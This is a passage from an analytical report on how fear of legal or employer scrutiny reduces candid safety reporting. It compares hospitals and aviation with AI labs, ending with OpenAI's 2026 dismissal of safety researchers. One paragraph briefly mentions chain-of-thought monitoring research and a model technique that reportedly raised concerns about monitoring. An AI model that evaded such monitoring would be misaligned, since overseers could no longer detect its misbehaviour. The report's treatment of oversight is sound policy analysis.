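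The protection cannot explain all of this growth, because Denmark introduced it together with the duty to report and the reporting system, then greatly widened the group who had to report. Fear of lawsuits was also probably modest to begin with, since Denmark had compensated injured patients since 1992 through an insurance scheme that does not require them to sue a doctor. Still, Denmark shows that a government can require reports while restricting their use, and that people will file them in large numbers.

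Richardson and McKie (2008), in *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events*, surveyed Australian safety experts about similar ideas. The 20 who completed the survey thought mandatory reporting and immunity from lawsuits over reported events would be about equally effective. They expected mandatory reporting to have a major effect within about a year and a half, but immunity, paired with a no-blame compensation fund, to take more than eight years. These are a small panel's guesses, but they suggest why governments usually start with the duty to report.

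This kind of protection covers only the report, so Danish authorities can still investigate a death using the medical record or a family's complaint. In 2017 a Danish appeal court fined a young doctor over the care of a diabetic patient who had died, and the Supreme Court acquitted the doctor the following year. A doctor who knows about that case may hesitate to report an error even though the law forbids anyone to use the report itself.

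### What hospital leaders expected

In a *JAMA* study, Weissman and colleagues (2005) surveyed hospital leaders in six US states about reporting errors to the state government. Two states required reports and made them public, two required reports but kept them confidential, and two had no mandatory system. The researchers approached 320 hospitals, and the chief executives or chief operating officers of 203 replied.

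Of the leaders who replied, 69 percent thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital. Seventy-nine percent expected it to encourage lawsuits, and 73 percent thought it would have no effect on patient safety or would harm it.

These predictions come from hospital executives, who have reason to prefer confidentiality. Even in states that already published reports, most leaders wanted the hospital's name kept private, though 22 percent were willing to name it, compared with 4 to 6 percent elsewhere. Experience with public reporting may have eased their concerns, or those states may have adopted it because their hospitals resisted it less.

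The survey also asked what the hospital would do after various hypothetical injuries. Up to 92 percent of leaders said they would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer would report a moderate or minor one, even when they would tell the patient or family about it. Fear of lawsuits does not explain that gap very well, because the patient is the person most likely to sue. A dislike of paperwork or official attention seems at least as plausible.

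### Two divisions of one hospital

Interviews can show how people reason about a legal threat, but not how common each reaction is. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016), in *Incident reporting systems*, interviewed 85 staff at a teaching hospital in Ontario, Canada. Forty worked in general internal medicine and 45 in obstetrics and neonatology (newborn care). Both divisions used the same electronic reporting system.

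| | General internal medicine | Obstetrics and neonatology |
|---|---|---|
| Who files reports | Mostly nurses | Several professions |
| What they report | Mostly falls and medication errors | Harm and near misses |
| Who reviews them | A nurse leader and a doctor, separately | Committees from several professions |
| What training covered | How to fill in the form | Why to report, as well as how |
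| Threat of lawsuits | Moderate; discouraged doctors from reporting | Very high; encouraged reporting |

Doctors in general medicine said they were unsure where a report might end up and worried that it could lead to legal trouble. Some also feared angering a colleague by reporting them.

Obstetric staff faced a much greater legal threat and drew the opposite conclusion. Injuries at birth can cause lifelong disability, so the claims are large. In Ontario, a family can sue until two years after the child reaches adulthood, while an adult patient has only a few years. One respiratory therapist noted that a case could return after a decade and asked what staff would do "if you have no record of it." An obstetrics doctor argued that lawyers get involved because a patient was harmed, not because someone filed a report, so it was better to report problems and prevent the harm.

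These staff expected the written record to protect them, so L, the author's loss in the earlier calculation about whether to write, was negative for them.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that use of the reporting system rises with the threat of litigation, but two divisions are too few to establish that. Obstetrics had designed its own reporting system years earlier and adapted the new one to its needs. Its staff had also taken a course in which doctors and nurses trained together and practiced questioning one another. The Society of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists of Canada had created the course partly because lawsuits were costly. Litigation may therefore have helped reporting indirectly, by persuading the profession to pay for better training. Staff who faced the same threat without that training might well report less.

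Obstetrics and neonatology staff could also see what reporting achieved. When neonatal staff began recording every time a baby's breathing tube came out by accident, they found it was happening more often than any one of them had realized. A respiratory therapist led a project to prevent it, and by the time of the interview the unit had gone a record 135 days without it happening. In general medicine, one nurse said of filing a report, "It does nothing for me," and nobody described a comparable result.

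### Harm that goes unreported anyway

Hospitals with strong legal protection still fail to capture most errors, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main obstacle. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors look for harm in the medical records of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether anyone had reported those events internally. Staff had reported only 14 percent of them.

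Hospital administrators said that staff had not recognized about six in ten of all the harmful events as something to report. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported, but they had missed these. The hospitals had reporting systems and most states had a peer-review privilege, but neither was enough to make reporting routine.

Research from Sweden supports the same conclusion. Since the 1970s, Swedish patients have been able to claim compensation from an insurance scheme without proving fault. Yet *Patient safety in primary care* describes a study of 113 claims involving death or serious injury, which found that medical officers had reported only 20 percent of the cases to the national health board. The board also supervised health professionals, so fear of discipline may have discouraged reports even though fear of a lawsuit was low.

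Staff give several reasons for not reporting errors. Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi (2023), in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, surveyed 211 people at a Saudi cancer center. Worry about legal action was a barrier for 59 percent, and 61 percent did not want to get into trouble. Nearly half feared discipline or unfair blame, and a third said they never got feedback on a report.

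When asked what would help, those nurses chose clear guidelines most often (114 of 139), while legal protection came eighth (105). The ranking deserves little weight because the nurses wanted almost everything on the list. Surveys like this can show that legal fear is common, but when people tick six barriers out of fifteen, their answers don't show which one stopped them on a particular occasion.

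Fear of legal consequences was less prominent in a Kuwaiti hospital, where Ahmed, Saada and colleagues (2019), in *Medical errors*, found that 55 percent of 203 staff did not report errors. The main reasons were the organization's culture, lack of knowledge and complicated forms. Respondents also wrote in other reasons, including fear of prosecution. About half of the respondents were pharmacists, who may worry less about malpractice suits than surgeons do.

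Indonesia's experience suggests that formal anonymity is not enough to get hospitals to report either. Its national system does not name the hospital that sends a report, but only 12 percent of hospitals reported anything in 2019. Dhamanti, Leggat and colleagues (2022), in *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, interviewed 25 health leaders, some of whom said hospitals did not believe the system was confidential. Others complained that nobody had trained the hospitals or told them what became of their reports. Fixing the law would address the doubts about confidentiality, but people who expect no benefit from reporting would still have a reason to stay silent.

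### The Bawa-Garba case

A false belief about how a record was used can also frighten people. In 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee pediatrician who had treated him, of gross negligence manslaughter. The High Court ordered her removal from the medical register in January 2018 at the request of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors.

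Many doctors were angry because the hospital had been short of staff that day and its computer system had failed. They were also alarmed by reports that prosecutors had used her reflective notes against her. British trainees must write such notes about difficult cases and what they might have done differently. Some doctors said they would stop writing honest reflections, and representatives of family doctors backed a boycott of written reflection until doctors had better safeguards.

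The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defense, said the notes in her training portfolio were not part of the evidence before the jury. But the fear had some basis. A senior doctor had filled in a form after talking with her about the boy's death, and according to accounts of the case, that form reached the investigation. No law prevented a court from ordering a doctor to hand over reflective notes, either.

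The GMC said it would not ask for reflective notes when investigating a doctor. In June 2018 a government review led by Norman Williams recommended removing the GMC's power to demand them, but it did not propose to stop courts from obtaining them. In August the Court of Appeal restored Bawa-Garba's place on the register, subject to a suspension.

Trainees reacted to what they believed had happened in court, which makes it harder to identify what causes a chilling effect. Their estimate of the chance that someone would use their notes against them, p in the earlier model, rose sharply after a single trial in which no such use had occurred. The calls for a boycott are good evidence of anger and fear, but they do not establish how much less frank the notes became. A trainee who wrote blander notes would still have met the requirement, and a supervisor might not have noticed.

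### England's protected investigations

England has since given one body much stronger protection. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which took its current form in October 2023, investigates serious risks to patients to prevent them from recurring, without assigning blame. It can compel people to answer questions and provide documents, and it is generally forbidden to pass on what it collects.

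The legal term "protected material" covers information the body holds for an investigation and has not lawfully published, such as interview recordings and investigators' notes. The body may not give it to an employer, the GMC or a family's lawyer. It can disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients, or to prosecute someone for obstructing an investigation. Anyone else, including a coroner, has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations if disclosure makes witnesses less willing to talk.

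This protection covers only the investigators' copy. If a hospital gives them an incident report, the police or a patient can still seek the original from the hospital. Bawa-Garba's own copy of her portfolio would have been just as open to such requests. The arrangement therefore gives little protection to doctors' routine messages to colleagues.

Action against Medical Accidents, a charity that helps injured patients, objected to the plan while Parliament was considering it. The charity feared that families would be unable to learn what staff had said about their relative's care. The investigating body publishes reports with its conclusions, but families have to trust its summary of the evidence.

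Staff trust in the promise may also depend on the body's independence. In July 2025 a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended moving the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The law could still keep protected material from the commission's inspectors, but a nurse deciding how much to say might not trust one part of an organization to withhold it from another.

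### How large the legal effect could be

The inspector general's figures give a rough upper limit on how much legal fear reduces reporting in hospitals that already have legal protection. If fear explained every missed report of the kinds of events staff usually report, removing it would raise reporting from 14 percent of harmful events to about 40 percent. The true effect is surely smaller, since people also forget, run out of time or assume that someone else has filed the report. It could exceed the limit only if fear also led staff to decide that an injury was not "harm", which is possible but would be hard to detect.

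This calculation does not show what would happen if hospitals lost the protection they have. Florida is the closest thing to a test, and the best-supported change there was in how much doctors wrote rather than how much they reviewed. On the evidence overall, legal exposure probably reduces frank writing noticeably but is probably not the largest obstacle to reporting. Nobody has reliably estimated the percentage by which it reduces frank writing.

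The chilling effect on individuals may be weaker at an AI lab than in a hospital, where a doctor who reports their own error may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against them. But a hospital would still treat patients and keep charts if all incident reports stopped, and accreditors would still require peer review. Much of a lab's safety work is voluntary, so legal caution could lead the lab to stop investigating problems as well as recording them.

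Medical records also made the inspector general's study possible. Staff have to keep a chart whether or not they file a report, so reviewers could find the harm and then check who had reported it. A lab's test logs could be used the same way if the lab kept them complete and let an outsider compare them with the concerns its researchers had raised.

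## Aviation: reports the regulator agreed not to use

Aviation already allows that kind of comparison, because radar and flight recorders capture many errors whether or not anyone reports them. It also has the longest experience of a regulator promising not to punish people for what they report.

The promise followed the crash of a TWA Boeing 727, which hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood air traffic control's wording and descended too early. United Airlines crews had also found such wording confusing, and one had an incident in October that foreshadowed the crash. AOPA, an association of US private pilots, quotes Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting program, as saying that when United told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency "didn't know what to do with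 the information."

In the spring of 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes and offered them limited immunity. But it could also suspend their licenses, and by Connell's account it had received no reports after six months. The main pilots' union told the FAA that another organization had to receive the reports and proposed NASA, which does aviation research and cannot punish pilots. The FAA may have given up on collecting reports itself sooner than Connell suggests, since Aviation Safety dates the draft agreement with NASA to August, about four months after the program began.

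NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA, opened on April 15, 1976, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Pilots and others soon filed about 3,000 reports a year. The FAA had also offered leniency under its own earlier program, so people probably reported more to ASRS because NASA received the reports instead of the FAA.

### One report's path through NASA

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude and the plane climbs 400 feet too high before the captain notices. The officer can describe the mistake on a paper form or online, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains. The top of the form is an identification strip for the officer's name, address and telephone number. The report then goes through several steps:

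1. Analysts, mostly retired pilots and controllers, check whether it describes an accident, a crime or an urgent hazard. They send a warning without names to anyone who can fix an urgent hazard.
2. An analyst may telephone the officer to ask about things the form missed, such as tiredness or a confusing display.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the account.
4. It stamps the strip with the date and mails it back to the officer, keeping no copy.
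5. It codes the report and may add the account to a public database or quote it in a newsletter.

The telephone call is possible only because reports are confidential rather than anonymous. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, Hudson pointed out that anonymous reports invite mischief and usually leave investigators unable to find out more. NASA says it has never revealed who filed a report. It doesn't check whether the accounts are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

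The officer gets two kinds of protection. An FAA rule forbids the agency to use a NASA report in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those on with the name attached. The FAA might still learn of the altitude error from radar. In that case it can record a violation but will not fine the officer or suspend their license if:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident, crime or lack of competence;
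- the FAA has found no other violation by the officer in the past five years;
- the officer can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report, so a pilot who reports is better protected from penalties than one who stays silent. This skews the database, since pilots have the most reason to report errors that radar probably caught. ASRS reports are therefore much more useful for learning how things go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

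The number of safety reports sent to NASA has roughly quadrupled. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives 32,000 a year, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month, or about 132,000 a year. Part of the increase comes from airlines, which now forward many of their employees' reports electronically.

### Airline programs with the regulator in the room

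Those employees usually file through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an airline runs with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one member from each organization reads the report and decides by consensus whether to accept it. The program excludes reports involving deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, drug or alcohol use, or false statements. If the committee accepts the first officer's report, the FAA takes no punitive action, and the committee may recommend retraining or a clearer checklist.

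A second program, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), collects data from routine flights. Software flags events such as an approach that was too fast or too high, and a pilot's report may explain why it happened. The airline hides the crew's identity from most of its staff, but a gatekeeper, often from the union, can identify the pilots and ask them about the event. Since 2001 an FAA rule has barred the agency from using the data for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

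ASAP is closer than ASRS to regulator access at a lab, because an FAA official reads the reports. People still file them, which suggests that staff can be candid with a regulator if they trust the limits on how it will use their reports.

Airlines also have to keep the promise not to use reports against pilots. Around 2008, reporting programs for pilots stopped at several airlines, including American, Delta and Comair, as unions and managers argued over whether companies were disciplining pilots who reported. The programs later resumed. The FAA's own promise was not the main complaint, so the shutdowns largely reflected pilots' fear of their employers, which outside access can't explain.

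### The Comair reports

A 1996 federal statute lets the FAA promise not to publish safety information that airlines submit voluntarily. But the statute binds the agency and has no provision for keeping an airline's own copy from a court.

That gap became important after August 27, 2006, when a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, which was too short, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. Lawyers for the victims' families asked for Comair's ASAP reports, and a magistrate judge ordered the airline to produce some of them. Comair objected, and the district judge considered the objection in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Ky, August 27, 2006* (Forester, 2008).

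Comair admitted that Congress had created no privilege for ASAP reports but asked the court to read one into the 1996 statute. Forester refused, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). He also rejected a privilege for self-critical analysis, which some courts have used to protect an organization's frank review of its own failures. Comair had some precedent for its request, since a federal court in Florida had recognized a qualified privilege for ASAP reports in 1997. But Congress had expressly shielded hospitals' safety reports in 2005 and had not done the same for airlines.

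The FAA, Southwest Airlines and the pilots' union all supported Comair. Claims Journal (2008) reported that the judge had allowed the reports into evidence, but the order concerned discovery, which doesn't determine what a jury may see. The Regional Airline Association called the ruling a threat to the whole program, according to AIN (2008). Comair stopped resisting in March, when it faced a request for sanctions. The reports described at least four runway errors by Comair's pilots, according to a news story reposted on a pilots' forum in *The End of ASAP?* (Shore Guy, 2008).

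The families needed to know about exactly those errors. *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023), published by a law firm that represents crash victims, argues that discovery in the case revealed important new evidence. Comair had marked almost every document it produced as confidential, and the public learned of that evidence only after a court rebuked the airline.

Nobody appears to have published a count showing that pilots reported less after the ruling. In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from releasing ASAP reports to people who request public records, but it still did not protect the reports from discovery in lawsuits. The programs continued to spread, despite predictions that they would collapse. Pilots may have tolerated the risk because lawsuits are rare and the airline, rather than the pilot, usually pays.

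### Denmark's reports fall and recover

Denmark's aviation regulator had long received pilots' reports in confidence, but in 1997 the freedom-of-information law forced it to reveal their contents to outsiders. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. The accident investigation board also stopped giving the regulator supplemental information. The law did not protect the reports until several years after outsiders gained access.

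Pilots appear to have withdrawn because the regulator could no longer keep their reports private. Its access had not changed, since it could read the reports in both years. This is some of the best evidence in any industry of a chilling effect on safety reports. However, Christensen gave no yearly counts and worked for the regulator, which had wanted a secrecy law.

Parliament unanimously passed that law in 2001. It made reporting compulsory and confidential, with penalties for officials who revealed a reporter's identity. Anyone who reported within 72 hours became immune from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse.

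The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) reports the best-known result, that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But Hudson, citing the head of incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic control company, explains that controllers had previously reported only separation losses, in which aircraft come too close together.

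| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controllers' reports | 15 | 980 | No, because the earlier figure covers only separation losses |
| Separation losses | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year | Mostly, but reporting also became compulsory |
| Pilots' flight reports | No count given | Up more than 75 percent | Mostly, with the same caution |
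| All aviation reports | No count given | 3,617 in 2002 | There is no earlier total |

The last two rows come from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The paper attributes about 24 percent of the 2002 reports, or roughly 870, to air traffic control, so the figure of 980 is plausible. The figure of 15 is misleading. A fair reading is that reports of separation losses roughly tripled and controllers began reporting hundreds of lesser problems.

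Some of the rise in pilots' reports may have been a recovery. If the number of reports halved by 1998 and stayed there until the law passed, a 75 percent increase would bring it to about 88 percent of the 1996 level. That assumes the two officials counted the same kinds of report, which isn't certain.

Besides the change in the law, the air traffic control company hired six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report electronically, and told them what it had learned from their reports. Requiring reports was probably not enough on its own. New Zealand also required them, but its regulator told the Global Aviation Information Network that many people still hesitated to file them because the law made careless errors an offense.

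### Dutch controllers on trial

European aviation officials cite a Dutch prosecution more often than any other case. On December 10, 1998, the tower at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Boeing 767 to take off while a tug was pulling a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta crew saw the 747 and stopped in time. The air traffic control organization, LVNL, investigated and gave its report to several authorities, including the aviation police. In October 2000 prosecutors decided to charge three controllers. In November 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

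According to FlightGlobal, LVNL said that controllers had halved their reporting after the prosecution. LVNL (2024) later wrote that safety reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. The Algemene Rekenkamer (2004), the Dutch court of audit, obtained LVNL's monthly figures, and its audit makes the timing and size of the fall look less clear.

The auditors found a dip in reports in the autumn of 2000 and suggested that the start of the prosecution might explain it. But reports were rising again by February or March 2003, only a few months after the convictions. LVNL also didn't record whether a report came from a controller or someone else, such as an airline. The published totals therefore can't confirm that controllers' own reports halved, but they can't rule out a fall either.

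The audit found that controllers were not reporting everything. They reported faulty procedures but usually not their own mistakes, and their support for internal investigations was weakening. The auditors listed the trial as a third cause and said they could not separate the effects. LVNL attributed the recovery in reporting to telling staff about plans to protect their personal data, but the auditors noted that more air traffic could also produce more incidents to report.

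Houtman (2009) collected 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires from people in aviation and the justice system for *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*. Houtman had spent some 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL. The paper linked prosecution to less willingness to report in some fields. But many pilots and controllers did not know their legal position, so the threat of prosecution could not deter them from speaking, and they would incriminate themselves to the police without consulting a lawyer. One young pilot was appalled to learn that an honest account of a collision could lead to her arrest.

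The Netherlands has since restricted prosecutors' use of occurrence reports. Prosecutors generally cannot see a report unless the bureau that receives it suspects intent or gross negligence, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Decision* (2023). A report can't serve as evidence against its author, though it can against other people. LVNL says no one has prosecuted a commercial aviation case for more than ten years and that its reporting culture is now excellent. It also says its experience is one of the only reported cases in air traffic control where prosecution reduced reporting. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that reporting had not fallen similarly across Europe.

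### More candor or more incidents

A rise in reports can mean that people are more open or that more is going wrong, and a fall is just as ambiguous. ACSF, which runs ASAP for charter operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. It said the drop might mean that flying had become safer, that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure, or that fewer people were taking part.

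AIN (2025) thought lower participation was the more likely explanation because reports to NASA remained high. This is weak evidence, since charter crews file only a small part of NASA's reports and could have stopped reporting without noticeably changing the total. It is also unclear why reports are falling in the US military's transport fleet, which expected 543 in fiscal year 2025, down from 688 the year before, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026).

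Researchers can better distinguish a rise in errors from a rise in reporting where machines detect the errors. Reported errors by US air traffic controllers rose 53 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, and the FAA attributed the increase to a new voluntary reporting program. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that errors had risen 39 percent at the centers that handle high-altitude traffic, where software had flagged such errors automatically for years. A change in candor could hardly have caused that increase, so much of the overall rise was probably real.

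If people become more candid, they should report more minor events and more of their own mistakes, but about the same number of serious events that others would notice anyway. Denmark's figures partly fit that pattern, because reports of lesser problems grew far more than reports of losses of separation between aircraft.

### Cockpit recordings and investigators' interviews

A cockpit voice recorder captures informal talk between colleagues, much as a chat channel does, and pilots cannot choose what it keeps. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, therefore sets a standard for accident investigators. Under it, they should not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or their own analysts' opinions for purposes other than the investigation unless the proper authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Hudson notes that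 Australia punishes unauthorized disclosure of a recording with up to two years in prison, though there are exceptions for some criminal cases.

US law protects cockpit audio more strictly than transcripts of it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, may not release the recording but publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. A party to a lawsuit can get the audio only if a judge first reviews it privately and finds that the transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict who may hear it.

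One such request followed the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York. According to Holland & Knight (2010), the court reasoned that it was fairer to let the parties examine the raw recording, which it said is often "the only piece of neutral evidence" after a crash. Disclosure could no longer interfere with the NTSB's investigation because the agency had finished its work. The court limited distribution of the recording to protect the crew's privacy and reduce the risk of prejudicing jurors.

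That reasoning focuses more on the investigation that has just ended than on the next one, whose witnesses may have read about the ruling. Witness interviews have even less protection, because the NTSB routinely publishes summaries or transcripts of them. In a damages suit, lawyers can use the facts the NTSB gathers, but not its official report on the cause.

Short retention has also protected pilots, but it can erase evidence. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone saved it. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. A lab's chat log may go back years, and no comparable statute requires a judge to consider a summary before the full log.

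### The Boeing messages

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what an overseer can miss by relying on formal channels. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know how powerful the final version was.

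In October 2019 Congress obtained instant messages from November 2016 in which Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, described MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator. He added, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Boeing had given the messages to the Justice Department months earlier but had not shown them to the FAA. In a larger batch that followed in January 2020, one employee called the plane "designed by clowns," and others discussed how to keep regulators from requiring simulator training.

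From these messages, Congress learned of private doubts and commercial pressure that were not in Boeing's certification papers. The messages were less reliable as proof of what had happened. Forkner's lawyers said the chat concerned a malfunctioning simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of deceiving the FAA. An engineer could reasonably conclude from the case that a careless joke about lying may lead to a criminal trial. No published study has measured whether Boeing's staff wrote less frankly afterward.

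Boeing employees had been reluctant to use official channels well before the release. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress later ordered a review by an expert panel, which conducted more than 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024. The panel found that employees were confused about which reporting system to use and doubted that it would protect their identity. Managers who decided an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's complaint.

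After the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing said that reports through its internal Speak Up system had risen by more than 500 percent, which it took as a sign that staff no longer feared retaliation. But the accident had also sent inspectors and managers looking for defects, so there was more to report. If an AI lab cites its own confidential channel as a reason to keep overseers out of staff messages, the overseers should ask whether the most worried employees use that channel.

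## What is known about candor inside AI labs

Boeing's survey at least gave outsiders a figure for how many employees feared the consequences of reporting pressure. Public evidence about AI labs comes mostly from dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and complaints, which don't measure how willing staff are to write down safety concerns. These incidents may make labs look worse than they are, because routine frank messages never make the news, but they also miss employees who quietly stop writing down their concerns.

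A useful survey would have to ask staff who held back concerns which potential reader they were worried about. A general question about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns wouldn't distinguish fear of a hostile manager from fear of a subpoena. Staff would also have to trust that their employer couldn't trace their answers, which would probably be hardest for those with the most to report.

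### Complaints from 2024

Complaints about candor at OpenAI predate the current investigations. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks. He also said the company's communications staff were gaining influence. His complaint was about publication, and people who cannot publish may still argue freely in a private channel.

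Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer, because it began with an internal document. Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI and wrote a memo criticizing its security, which he shared with the board after a serious security incident. By his account, retold in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI later fired him over an alleged leak. He says this was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, and that the company told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. If his account is right, writing to the company's own directors led to a harsher penalty for the alleged leak.

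In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," which VentureBeat printed in full. They wanted regulators to hear more from them, and asked companies to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. The sample is tiny, but it shows behavior rather than opinion, and it suggests that people with a job to lose were more careful.

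### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the breach at OpenAI's invitation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

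OpenAI reportedly fired the safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). This setting deletes each message after a chosen time. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the breach with METR.

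OpenAI has described the offense only in general terms. It told The Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. On October 9 it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the firings to METR or to the breach.

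The three give different accounts of what the company told them:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
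- Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other labs on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Wang's account concerns what she read, while the other two cases concern what the employees told outsiders, so one explanation may not fit all three dismissals. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information involved concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company can have good reasons to protect. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a security lapse or used one as a pretext.

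On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that messages inside and outside the company about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

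This is the most direct public statement that people at an AI lab have become less candid, but it is weak as a measurement. The writers had lost their jobs a week earlier and no longer had access to the channels they were describing. They also had an interest in arguing that the firings did wider damage. But they had recent friends on the safety team, and the mechanism they describe is plausible. People can be frightened by a dismissal without knowing the true reason for it, and vague reasons may well frighten more people than a specific one.

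Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. In 11 sets of questions, to be answered by November 13, they asked, among other things, what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

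### When the employer is the reader

The employer read the researchers' messages on their personal phones, which staff tend to think of as out of the company's sight. In the earlier calculation about whether to write, this raises r, the penalty for offending one's employer. Neither side's account of the dismissals involves a regulator or court reading the messages, so a rule limiting what regulators could do with internal messages would not have protected any of the three researchers.

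The disappearing messages look like an attempt to stay off the record, but it is hard to tell whom the researchers were hiding from, if anyone. Some people use the setting routinely for security, while others may want to avoid a lawsuit or a suspicious manager. OpenAI also had a fair reason to object, since a court or regulator might later need to know what the company's contact told an outside investigator, and someone could check that if the conversations had taken place on a company system.

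The deletion probably hurt the researchers too. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, but they may now be unable to prove it, because a phone check can find the setting but not the messages it has already deleted. Like the obstetric staff in Ontario, they might have been safer with a record.

A press article may have prompted the employer's suspicion. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring. The three say they were not the source and that the article undermined their work. OpenAI has not said that the leak prompted the phone checks. But a company has an obvious reason to look for the source of a leak, and staff can then face tighter discipline. Regulator access could have the same indirect effect if managers started asking who had written a message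 that an agency found.

Part of the letter suggests the opposite. The three wrote that until the week of their firing, staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. By then OpenAI had been fighting Elon Musk in court for two years, and its internal messages had become trial exhibits. If their description is accurate, the prospect of opposing lawyers reading their messages had not silenced the safety team. This is modest evidence, because the three had a reason to describe the old norms generously, to make their own conduct look ordinary.

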